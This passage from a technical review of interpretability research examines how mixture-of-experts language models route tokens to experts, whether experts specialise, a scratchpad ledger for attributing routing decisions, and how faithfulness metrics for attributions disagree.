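In the MLP sublayers, the current block has the largest weight, and removing it divides the probability of the correct answer by about 3.5. Removing the embedding, which has less than half that weight, divides it by about 590. Rescaling can't easily explain this difference, because at the average weights, removing the current block multiplies the remaining weights by 2.5, while removing the embedding multiplies them by only 1.3. Removing the previous block has no detectable effect in either type of sublayer.

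The effects also depend on depth. The embedding matters almost entirely in the MLPs of the first third of the layers, and the older blocks matter in the attention sublayers of the last third. No source was enough on its own. Accuracy fell to 0.240 when Javadov kept only the current block and to 0.215 with only the embedding, both slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

Part of the mismatch between weight and effect may come from averaging. The published weights are averages over all layers, but the embedding has its effect in early layers, where its weight could be well above 0.228 because the mix has only two to four sources. The weights also describe only the last position in the prompt, for questions the model answered correctly, while Javadov did not restrict the removals to that position. Comparing weights and effects layer by layer, at the same positions, would show how much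 of the mismatch remains. Even then, a weight gives only a source's proportion in the mix, while the source's effect also depends on the length of its vector and on what the sublayer does with the information.

The Kimi Team based its conclusions only on average weights. It reports that the embedding keeps a noticeable weight, "especially in pre-attention layers", and considers the overall pattern consistent with attention moving information across layers while MLPs work locally. In Javadov's model, removing the embedding from the attention sublayers had almost no effect, while removing it from the MLPs was the most damaging change. Because the models differ, this doesn't refute the Kimi Team's interpretation of its own model, but only an intervention on that model could confirm it.

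Javadov's evidence comes from one trained model and one artificial task, on which the model was right only 54% of the time. The study also didn't include a model that learned depth routing after ordinary training, so it can't show whether the pattern requires training with depth routing from the start.

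## What expert choices in language models mean

The saved expert choices of a mixture-of-experts language model record exactly which experts processed each token. They help explain the output only if each expert has a stable function that a person can describe, and researchers disagree about whether experts do.

### The trace of one token

*RPATH* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026) defines a token's routing pathway as the experts chosen at every layer and their weights. Each layer has its own experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers with 32 experts each and runs four experts per layer for each token. A token's pathway therefore lists 96 experts and 96 weights, and each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four.

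Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, published part of a trace for the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." The table shows the top two experts in the first layer for four of the tokens, with the tokens most typical of each expert:

| Token | First expert | Weight | Second expert | Weight |
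|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | film, Qu, movie | 0.95 | punctuation, Were | 0.05 |
| December | August, September, July | 0.74 | La, Er, par | 0.26 |
| 1995 | Tri, cost, red | 0.56 | national, intl., Pol | 0.44 |
| positive | is, Bell, Mah | 0.81 | August, Sept., July | 0.19 |

The choices for "film" and "December" make sense, but those for "1995" and "positive" don't, even though the trace records all four equally exactly. Ternovtsii and Bilak note that some experts in this layer respond to spelling more than to meaning.

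### How load balancing shapes the choices

Without a constraint, a router tends to send nearly all inputs to a few experts, and the rest never learn anything useful. Designers so add a penalty for uneven use. With 256 experts, an equal share is 0.39% of the traffic, and Ternovtsii and Bilak penalise any expert whose average routing probability falls below 0.05% or rises above 0.40%. Some of their earlier settings left about 30% of the experts unused, and the tuned penalty reduced this to between 0 and 6%.

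Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, worked out what such a penalty does to the router. Let $h$ be a token's hidden state, the vector that represents it at that layer, and $P$ the matrix that turns it into expert scores. For $N$ tokens and $E$ experts, their simplified penalty is

$$\left\lVert \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(Ph_i) - \frac1E\mathbf{1}\right\rVert^2$$

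Load balancing generally pushes the router to ignore what tokens have in common. Suppose all the hidden states share a component that adds 5 to expert A's score and nothing to expert B's. A then starts with a lead of 5 on every token and gets almost all of them. To balance the load, training has to make the shared component add the same amount to both scores, so the choice depends only on how the tokens differ.

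Tokens sent to the same expert often share a topic. *RouterInterp* points out that a small training batch contains few topics, so balancing the load requires spreading the tokens of one topic over many experts. It is unclear how far this applies to large models. OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which have room for many topics.

Wang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing penalty. Its hidden states grow more alike in deeper layers, and its routers give little weight to the direction those states share. Trinity-Mini balances its load without a penalty, and its routers didn't suppress the shared direction. But Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different algorithm, and its hidden states don't grow more alike with depth, so its routers had less to suppress.

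The penalty applies only during training. Afterwards, the router's choice depends on the hidden state and not on the experts' load, but the boundaries it learned between experts still reflect the quota.

### Similar hidden states go to similar experts

Wang and colleagues explain specialisation by the fact that the router is a linear map. If $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary, then for any two tokens

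$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi\rVert\cdot\lVert \Pi(h_i - h_j)\rVert + \text{a small remainder}$$

The difference between two tokens' router scores can't exceed the difference between their hidden states times a fixed number that measures the router's sensitivity, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern for pairs of tokens from 16 web texts, in the middle layer of five pretrained models.

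According to the abstract, similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the bound doesn't show that they are necessary. For example, a router could score expert A by the first number in a two-number hidden state and expert B by the negative of that number. The hidden states (2, 0) and (2, 9) would then get identical scores despite being far apart. In the measurements, many pairs of tokens with very different hidden states also had similar scores. Similar scores don't guarantee the same choice, either. In the example, (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) get nearly the same scores, but the first goes to A and the second to B because the routing margin is tiny.

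The bound does account for the finding that mathematical texts and ordinary web texts use different experts, since their hidden states differ. It also means that explaining an expert choice requires explaining the hidden state, a problem researchers also face in models without experts.

### One question, different experts

If experts specialized in subjects such as algebra, two solutions to the same problem should use mostly the same experts. Wang and colleagues took 60 language models' solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one.

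Two models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by only about 60%, roughly as much as one model's solutions to different problems. Repeated solutions by one model to the same problem overlapped far more.

The 60% overlap means little by itself, because two random lists would overlap by 67% if the load were perfectly even and covering 80% of the tokens took 80% of the experts. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Changing the author lowers the overlap about as much as changing the problem, so expert use seems to depend on how a solution is written as well as on what it solves. This rules out explaining the experts by subject alone, but they may still have functions that can be described.

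Wang and colleagues also found that the trace of a prompt poorly predicts the trace of the answer. They gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining a concept in plain language and explaining it in mathematical language. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read the two prompts. Once it began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and which would happen could not be predicted from the prompts.

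In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts can activate almost the same experts, as a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon did. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts. It rose substantially on generated answers, so the removed experts did matter. They suspect that these layers are preparing the standard phrases with which the model begins every answer. ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable overlap.

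### Many unrelated features per expert

*RouterInterp* proposes that an expert serves a collection of narrow, unrelated features instead of one broad domain. It gives two reasons, load balancing and interference. Related topics would compete for the same expert, whereas topics that rarely occur together can share one without interfering.

To test this, the paper used sparse autoencoders, the tool that supplies the concepts in *FaCT*, to break hidden states into features. It took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single topic should have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over 16.6 clusters on average. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the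 last layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

Both reference points are rough. A real domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so a value of 1 is a very strict standard. The figure of 16.6 is based on clusters of equal size, and random features would fall into fewer clusters if the sizes varied. Experts are clearly broader than one topic, but it is harder to say how close they are to random.

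The same features can be used to describe each expert. The method first estimates how much removing each feature would affect the expert's selection and keeps the 45 with the largest estimated effects. It then collects passages where one of these features is active, including some where the expert ran and some where it did not. A language model writes a description from these examples, and a second language model uses the description to judge whether the expert ran in each of 100 new passages. The expert ran in 15 of them. The judgments are scored by F1, and always answering "yes" would give a score of 0.26.

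| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert's output was largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The features help, but a score of 0.49 is modest. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the judge's "yes" answers were correct. Much of the loss seems to come from describing the features in words, since a regression that used the features directly scored 0.73 in a related test on single tokens.

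The forward pass produced the trace without extra computation, but interpreting it required a separately trained autoencoder and two other language models. The descriptions were worse in layers where the autoencoder reproduced the hidden states less accurately. The trace's interpretation therefore depends on a post hoc method and is subject to the errors of such methods.

### Evidence for narrower jobs

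In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion. They describe experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. They look for tokens where an expert adds a large vector to the hidden state, rather than relying on the router's choice alone, because a chosen expert may output a vector close to zero.

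Most of their descriptions scored above 0.8, but their test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. The positive examples also came from each expert's strongest activations. The second row of the table above shows *RouterInterp*'s version of their method on a broader sample. The two results are compatible if an expert has one main task, which dominates its strongest outputs, and many minor ones that account for much of the tokens routed to it.

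*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also reports fine-grained specialisation that people can interpret, and labels all 128 experts in one layer of a model. Some labels are coherent, such as "Java and Android programming", but "graph algorithms and blockchain protocols" and "programming string manipulation and recipes" look more like the mixtures that *RouterInterp* describes.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that single experts mix topics, and they look for meaning in the sequence of experts across layers. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens whose top experts matched at each of nine consecutive layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In another model, a colon took different paths in a time of day, in a Python type annotation and before a list or explanation.

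Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that share a path must be alike in many respects. A path may identify a kind of token precisely without showing what the experts do to it. Ye and colleagues studied six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, but they didn't alter any paths to see how the output would change.

They also split each hidden state exactly into a part that the router reads and a part that cannot affect its scores. A classifier given only the second part still predicted the top expert about 67% of the time. That part can't have caused the choice at that layer, so a feature that predicts routing well may not influence it.

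### Routers that people can inspect

The model behind the "film" example has a router designed for inspection. Each expert $i$ has a learned vector $a_i$, called a semantic anchor, and its score is

$$r_i = \tau\cos(h, a_i)$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant. The token goes to the experts whose anchors point most nearly in its direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak say that this makes every choice traceable in a way that an ordinary router doesn't allow. But an ordinary router also multiplies the hidden state by one vector per expert, and anyone can inspect those vectors and scores too. The cosine removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, which makes scores easier to compare, but an anchor is still a list of 512 numbers. The labels in the trace came from looking at which tokens each expert receives.

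Their own comparison supports this more limited view. In models with 295 million parameters, experts under cosine routing were no more coherent than under ordinary routing, according to similarity measures and three language-model judges. The judges classified 44 to 54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation and word endings. This evidence is descriptive, since none of the tests changed an expert and measured the effect on the output.

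Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, ran interventions on models of 76 to 84 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 tiny experts, and each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back. Comparing the written direction with the model's word vectors shows which words the expert promotes. Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning each has a single meaning, but found that only about 15% had a clear single topic and about 65% mixed topics to some degree.

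They tested four categories in two ways. Steering moves the router's reading of a token toward an expert's anchor, and suppression prevents the router from choosing the expert. The table shows the change in the probability of words in the category, on prompts related to it:

| Category | Steering | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +191% | −33.7% |
| Places | +41% | −23.2% |
| Numbers | +63% | 0.0% |
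| Connectives such as "moreover" | +7% | −0.4% |

On a wider set of 44 prompts, steering toward time had a median effect of +321%. Steering shows what an expert can do when the model is made to use it, but suppression is better evidence of what the expert normally does. Suppressing the experts for numbers and connectives had almost no effect, which Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute to the router rarely choosing them on these prompts. A label can therefore describe an expert's output correctly without explaining a particular prediction.

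Suppressing random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert out of 1,024 was probably not in use. Suppressing another expert that the router had chosen would be a fairer comparison. Stronger evidence comes from rewriting the output vector of the expert for places, which lowered the probability of place words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on others. Steering also worked with ordinary linear routers, so the causal effects don't depend on the readable design.

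### Sparser and smaller experts

Another approach is to make the neurons inside each expert easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which is based on the idea that neurons have clearer meanings when a layer has many of them and few are active. Its experts use ReLUs, and its router chooses the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons.

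*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the idea of a sparse autoencoder into the model's training. According to an explainer of *Monet*, each layer has about 250,000 experts, each meant to learn one specific task. With that many experts, far fewer topics have to share one.

Yang and colleagues compared the designs on small models trained on chess games, because the board position provides a known answer. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position. Switch is a standard mixture of experts.

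| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (GPT-2 design) | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312, 0.283 | 0.528, 0.482 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet scored below the ordinary network, perhaps because it builds its experts from shared parts, as Yang and colleagues suggest. The result comes from a paper proposing a rival design and covers only one game, so it is weak evidence about Monet's experts on text. Most of MoE-X's advantage over Switch comes from the ReLUs, which raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the new router.

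Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on text, using eight experts in models based on GPT-2 designs with 124 and 354 million parameters. It predicted text better than GPT-2, and descriptions of its neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of autoencoder features, or more accurate in the larger model. These tests assess what neurons represent, not how they affect the output, and they don't assess the choice of experts. The routing trace of MoE-X may be harder to interpret than usual because its router picks experts that will have few active neurons, regardless of their subject.

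### Experts assigned a topic in advance

Designers can also decide what an expert will hold and then test the label by removing the expert. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into designated experts of existing language models. The test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, alongside MMLU, which covers general subjects. For biology in the model Qwen3.5, removing the designated experts had these effects at two stages of the procedure:

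| Stage | WMDP, before and after removal | MMLU, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| After moving the knowledge | 81.8%, 62.9% | 80.4%, 78.6% |
| Final base model | 80.8%, 32.4% | 80.1%, 77.2% |

This is causal evidence in a modern language model that a labelled group of experts matters much more for its assigned topic than for others. The first row also shows the limits of such a label. At that stage the experts held biological knowledge, but without them the model still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a good deal of the model's biological knowledge was elsewhere.

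## A built-in ledger of routing decisions

A researcher can ask why a router chose an expert without knowing what that expert does. Javat and Kazakov designed the Scratchpad-Augmented Mixture-of-Experts (September 2026), a model that keeps a record for this purpose. They compared how well the record and post hoc attribution predicted which earlier steps had changed a routing decision.

### From writes to a routing margin

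Alongside its hidden state $x_\ell$, each token carries a second vector $s_\ell$ of 128 numbers, the scratchpad, which only the routers read. At layer $\ell$ the router scores the experts by

$$z_\ell = W_x x_\ell + W_s s_\ell$$

and picks the top two of 16. Those experts process $x_\ell$ alone. One more expert, the shared expert, runs for every token. From its output, a small trained component called the write head computes an update $u_\ell$ whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The model adds the update to the scratchpad and keeps every entry between −5 and 5:

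$$s_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{clip}(s_\ell + u_\ell,\ -5,\ 5), \qquad \Delta s_\ell = s_{\ell+1} - s_\ell$$

The ledger stores $\Delta s_\ell$, the change that remains after the limit is applied. With a limit of 5, if an entry is 4.8 and the write head outputs 0.6, the ledger records 0.2.

The scratchpad starts at zero, so its value at layer $L$ is the sum of all earlier writes, because the intermediate states cancel:

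$$s_L = (s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_L - s_{L-1}) = \sum_{\ell<L} \Delta s_\ell$$

Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the weights that the router at layer $L$ applies to the scratchpad for experts $a$ and $b$. The scratchpad's part of the routing margin is then

$$(w_a - w_b)^\top s_L = \sum_{\ell<L} (w_a - w_b)^\top \Delta s_\ell$$

Suppose the scratchpad holds a single number, three layers write +0.8, −0.3 and +0.2 to it, and expert A's weight exceeds expert B's by 1. The ledger entries then equal the writes, and they sum to a margin of 0.7 in favour of A. For a later pair of experts whose weights differ by −0.5, the same writes contribute −0.4, +0.15 and −0.1. The model stores each write once, and an analyst can use it to examine any later choice.

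Javat and Kazakov point out that this algebra works for any recorded state that changes from layer to layer. Their design adds a state used only for routing, and each entry in its ledger corresponds to one write that an experimenter can remove.

### How much the routers use the scratchpad

Javat and Kazakov started from two small pretrained language models, SmolLM2-135M with 30 layers and Gemma-270M with 18. They copied each model's MLPs into experts, partly randomised the copies, and trained the resulting 1.4-billion-parameter models on about 31 billion tokens. They compared the scratchpad with an ordinary mixture of experts and with a control whose scratchpad keeps only the latest write. They trained each of these three versions from both base models with three random seeds, for 18 models in total.

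The scratchpad adds 0.62% to the number of arithmetic operations per token for SmolLM2 and 0.34% for Gemma. Running times differed more. On single texts, the SmolLM2 version took a fifth longer than the ordinary model, while the Gemma version took an eighth less time. Prediction quality hardly changed, although Gemma's benchmark scores varied too much between seeds to rule out a loss of more than one percentage point.

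When the experimenters removed only the scratchpad's term from a router's scores, the chosen pair of experts changed in 87.6% of decisions for SmolLM2 and 69.9% for Gemma. Halving the term changed the pair in 29% and 35% of decisions, respectively. The trained routers clearly depend on the scratchpad, but removing the whole term is a drastic change that never occurred in training. The experimenters also didn't rerun the later layers, so these percentages don't measure any effect on the output.

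Writes older than the latest one supplied 91.7% of the absolute contributions in the ledger for SmolLM2 and 90.3% for Gemma. The routers in this analysis had between 5 and 22 earlier writes to draw on, so the older writes would have supplied 92.3% and 88.4% if every write had contributed equally. The latest write therefore doesn't dominate, but these figures don't show that older writes are especially strong.

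The control gives better evidence that accumulation matters. Classifiers predicted the top expert four or eight layers later more accurately from the accumulated scratchpad than from the control's, by 19.4 percentage points for SmolLM2 and 12.2 for Gemma. Part of this advantage could come from scale, because the control's entries never exceed 1 in size. The ordinary hidden state also contains the information. With a million training examples and predictions one layer ahead included, a 128-number summary of the hidden state gave 83.4% accuracy for SmolLM2 and 84.1% for Gemma, compared with 81.2% and 77.4% for the scratchpad.

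### Large entries and large effects

To test whether large ledger entries have large effects, Javat and Kazakov took one seed of each model and 96 routing decisions from 24 texts. For each decision, they examined the margin between the second-choice expert, which ran, and the third-choice expert, which narrowly missed being selected. They then removed each earlier write in turn by resetting the scratchpad to its value before the write, and reran all the later layers with nothing held fixed. This took 1,776 interventions for SmolLM2 and 1,344 for Gemma.

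The table compares three ways of ranking the writes in advance. Gradient times write is input times gradient applied to a write, with the margin as the output. The correlations are rank correlations between each method's ranking and the size of the actual change in the margin. A hit means the top-ranked write had the largest effect.

| Ranking | SmolLM2 correlation | SmolLM2 hits | Gemma correlation | Gemma hits |
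|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the write | 0.187 | 13.5% | 0.341 | 52.1% |
| Ledger entry | 0.369 | 25.0% | 0.823 | 80.2% |
| Gradient times write | 0.769 | 77.1% | 0.890 | 84.4% |

The exact record predicts effects less well than the gradient because it counts only one route. A write stays in the scratchpad until the router under study reads it, and the ledger entry measures this direct contribution. But the routers in between read the scratchpad too. Without the write, they weight the experts differently or choose other ones, which changes the hidden state and the later writes, and through them the margin. As long as no scratchpad entry reaches its limit,

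$$(\nabla_{s_{\ell+1}} m)^\top \Delta s_\ell = (w_a - w_b)^\top \Delta s_\ell + \text{effects through the layers in between}$$

where $m$ is the full margin. The first term on the right is the ledger entry. The ledger is therefore a gradient score with the layers in between held fixed, and it has the same blind spot as other attributions with frozen gates.

Adding invented indirect effects to the earlier example shows how far the two can diverge. The total is the amount by which the margin would fall without the write:

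| Write | Ledger entry | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Second | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Third | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

The ledger entries still sum to exactly 0.7, but the write with the largest entry has the smallest effect, and the rank correlation between entry size and effect size is −0.5. Trained language models without a scratchpad show a similar mismatch. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing an early layer has a large total effect but almost no direct effect.

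The limit on the scratchpad's entries can also make a write's recorded contribution differ from its effect. Suppose the limit is 5, an entry stands at 4.8, and two layers in a row propose adding 0.6. The ledger records 0.2 for the first write and 0 for the second. But if the first write is removed, the entry still reaches 5 because of the second. In an older SmolLM2 model, about a third of the entries at one layer had reached the limit. This may be one reason the ledger did worse for SmolLM2. Another may be that the routers studied were at layers 15 and 22, compared with 12 and 16 in Gemma, so indirect effects had more layers in which to build up, but both explanations are guesses.

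Gradient times write, like other gradient scores, misses the jump when a router switches to another expert. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error in such estimates for ordinary language models comes from how the later network responds, not from the component itself. Their second-order correction, applied in several steps, reduced the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But their error bounds assume a smooth network, and a model that switches between experts isn't smooth.

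*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that removing a component can also understate what it contributed, because later components adjust when an earlier one is missing. In the example, the first write added 0.8 to the margin in the actual forward pass. Someone who wants to know how the margin arose needs that number, while an engineer who wants to change the decision needs the total effect of 0.1.

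### A similar sum in ordinary models

A model doesn't need a scratchpad to have an exact sum for its routing scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use the fact that a token's hidden state is the sum of its embedding and the outputs $c$ of all earlier attention and expert layers. With the normalization step's divisor, $\mathrm{RMS}$, held at its recorded value, the score of expert $n$ splits into one term per component:

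$$\text{score}_n = \sum_c g_n \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot c}{\mathrm{RMS}}$$

Here $g_n$ is the router's vector for the expert, and $\gamma$ contains the normalization step's learned scales. The terms add up exactly to the whole score, whereas the ledger covers only the scratchpad's share.

Only differences between the experts' scores affect which experts are chosen, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much its terms vary across the experts. They studied four open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. Beyond the first few layers, earlier expert layers usually had more influence on routing than attention layers did. Some individual experts influenced routers many layers later. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 had unusually large and lasting influence.

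To check the measure, they deleted each layer-1 expert's terms from the scores of three later routers and recorded how far the top experts moved in the ranking. The rank correlation between influence and movement was between 0.58 and 0.71. This deletion edits the recorded sum, so the layers in between can't change their outputs in response. Li and colleagues also set the output of expert 9 in layer 1 to zero and let the model continue. The strong influence of layer 4 disappeared along with that of layer 1, which shows that the influence the sum assigned to layer 4 depended on an expert three layers earlier.

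Javat and Kazakov tested the method on their own ordinary models, removing whole components and rerunning the later layers. They adapted the score to the margin between the second and third choices. The adapted score's rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.570 for SmolLM2 and 0.620 for Gemma. Gradient times component again did better, at 0.721 and 0.782.

The ledger's scores and the post hoc sum's scores are not directly comparable, so they don't show which method is better on SmolLM2 or Gemma. The ledger ranks writes to a small scratchpad, while the post hoc method ranks the components of the full hidden state, and there are three times as many components as writes. The models were also trained differently, and the ledger's results come from one seed while the others come from three. A crude ranking by length scores 0.662 on SmolLM2 and 0.600 on Gemma for the components, but only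 0.187 and 0.341 for the writes, so effects are easier to predict in the ordinary models. The ledger clearly improves on this baseline in both families, while the post hoc sum does worse than the baseline on SmolLM2 and barely better on Gemma.

The choice of intervention can change such correlations even within one model. *FlyHack* (2026) scored the connections in a visual model whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. The rank correlation between the scores and the experimental results was 0.900 when both were based on setting a connection to zero, but 0.190 when the scores assumed zero and the experiment used another value.

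### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger's main omission is everything that reaches the router through the ordinary hidden state. In the three-write example, the scratchpad puts expert A ahead of B by 0.7. If the hidden state puts B ahead by 0.9, the router ranks B higher. The ledger's entries are still correct, but they list contributions toward A, the lower-ranked expert.

The ledger also doesn't show why a write was made. The write head computes each write from the shared expert's output, which depends on the hidden state. An entry therefore identifies the layer that favoured an expert, but not the words in the text responsible.

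An analyst could fill the first gap by applying the decomposition of Li and colleagues to the hidden state's share of the margin. The two sums would add up to exactly the full margin, but the added part would be post hoc and need no scratchpad. The built-in part is mainly more convenient, because an analyst who has saved the writes can examine any later choice without a rerun or a backward pass. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the writes take up 15 megabytes for SmolLM2 and 9 for Gemma.

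Even a complete account of a routing decision may explain little about the output. When Javat and Kazakov removed the write with the largest ledger entry, the margin changed by an average of 0.28 for SmolLM2 and 0.43 for Gemma, but the next-word probabilities hardly changed (KL divergences of 0.0016 and 0.016, respectively).

One possible reason is that experts can be redundant. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed single experts from three ordinary mixture-of-experts models and measured the effect on the next word. Neither how often the router used an expert nor the expert's average routing weight reliably predicted the damage. The expert's weight for the particular token predicted it reliably only in the last layer of OLMoE, and only weakly there. Javadov found a similar gap between weights and effects in routing across depth.

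Engmann and colleagues also removed seven of the eight experts that OLMoE had chosen for a token. Doing this in the last layer lowered the typical probability of the correct next word by about 35%, but in the layers they tested in the first two thirds of the model, it lowered the probability by at most 8%. Even a perfect ledger for those earlier layers would therefore mostly explain choices that hardly affect the next word.

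## Tests of faithfulness and how they fail

Javat and Kazakov tested their ledger by removing recorded writes and rerunning the later layers. Researchers designed most other faithfulness tests for input scores, so these tests change the input and leave the model's internals alone. But a model can respond to the changed input through a different path from the original, which limits what these tests can show about the original path.

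### Removing and restoring features

*RISE* (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores that appeared in several earlier comparisons. An analyst ranks an image's pixels by attribution score, replaces a growing share of them with black or a blur, and records the model's probability $s$ for the predicted class at each step:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s\big(x_{-\text{top}\,q}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s\big(x_{-\text{bottom}\,q}\big)$$

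Here $Q$ is the list of shares tested, and $x_{-\text{top}\,q}$ is the image with the highest-ranked share $q$ of its pixels removed. A good explanation should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Deletion and insertion scores can rank the same method at opposite extremes. When *Beyond Output Faithfulness* compared 16 methods on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. This is probably because its high-ranked pixels are scattered, so removing them quickly ruins a picture, but restoring them doesn't produce a recognisable one.

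*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion's first steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank one. This preference favors the paper's own method, which scores best on deletion. The paper also found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, so both scores depend partly on how spread out a map is.

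For text, *ERASER* (2019) introduced two simpler scores. If $R$ is the set of words that the explanation selects, then

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{-R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_{R})$$

where $x_{-R}$ is the text without those words and $x_R$ is those words alone. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on the selected words, and a low sufficiency score means that they are enough to produce it. Redundancy undermines the first measure, because a word that the model used may score low if another word does the same job. *ERASER* also includes passages that human annotators marked as evidence, but agreement with them is a test of plausibility.

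### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), asks more of an explanation. The scores $\phi$ have to predict how far the output falls when an analyst subtracts an amount $I$ from the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Infidelity depends on which changes the analyst tries. The earlier model with a hard switch outputs $2x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ otherwise. At (1, 3), attribution with the branch held fixed predicts that the output changes by 0 per unit of $x_1$ and by 2 per unit of $x_2$. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.5 leaves the output at 6, as predicted, so the infidelity is 0. Lowering it by 2 flips the switch and reduces the output by 9, so the infidelity is 81.

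The 2019 paper shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. A method can therefore look best simply because the test uses the changes that suit it.

### How the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can contradict each other, using a model with four features that are each on or off. The model's score is 20 with all four on and 0 with all four off, and turning a feature on never lowers it. Starting with all four on, turning off just one lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations of the score of 20. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

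| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But its top two features alone produce a score of only 1, because most of their effect comes in combination with the others.

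According to Shanklin and colleagues, a test has to specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Infidelity samples many changes, penalises squared errors and averages them. Sufficiency makes one comparison and rewards a high remaining score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not determine these choices, so people have to make them according to the explanation's purpose.

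They apply this to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. The ranking is therefore a poor guide if the notice is meant to help people find errors in their records.

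*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews evidence that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with each other, and recommends reporting several of them and where they disagree. This is sensible when the purpose is unclear, but averaging the metrics would only hide the choice between them.

The four-feature model also shows that scores with an exact sum can still fail a causal test, because the sum doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. Giving every feature a score of 5 accounts for the full 20 but has an infidelity of 19.5. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 sum to only 18 but have an infidelity of 0.

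### Retraining after removal

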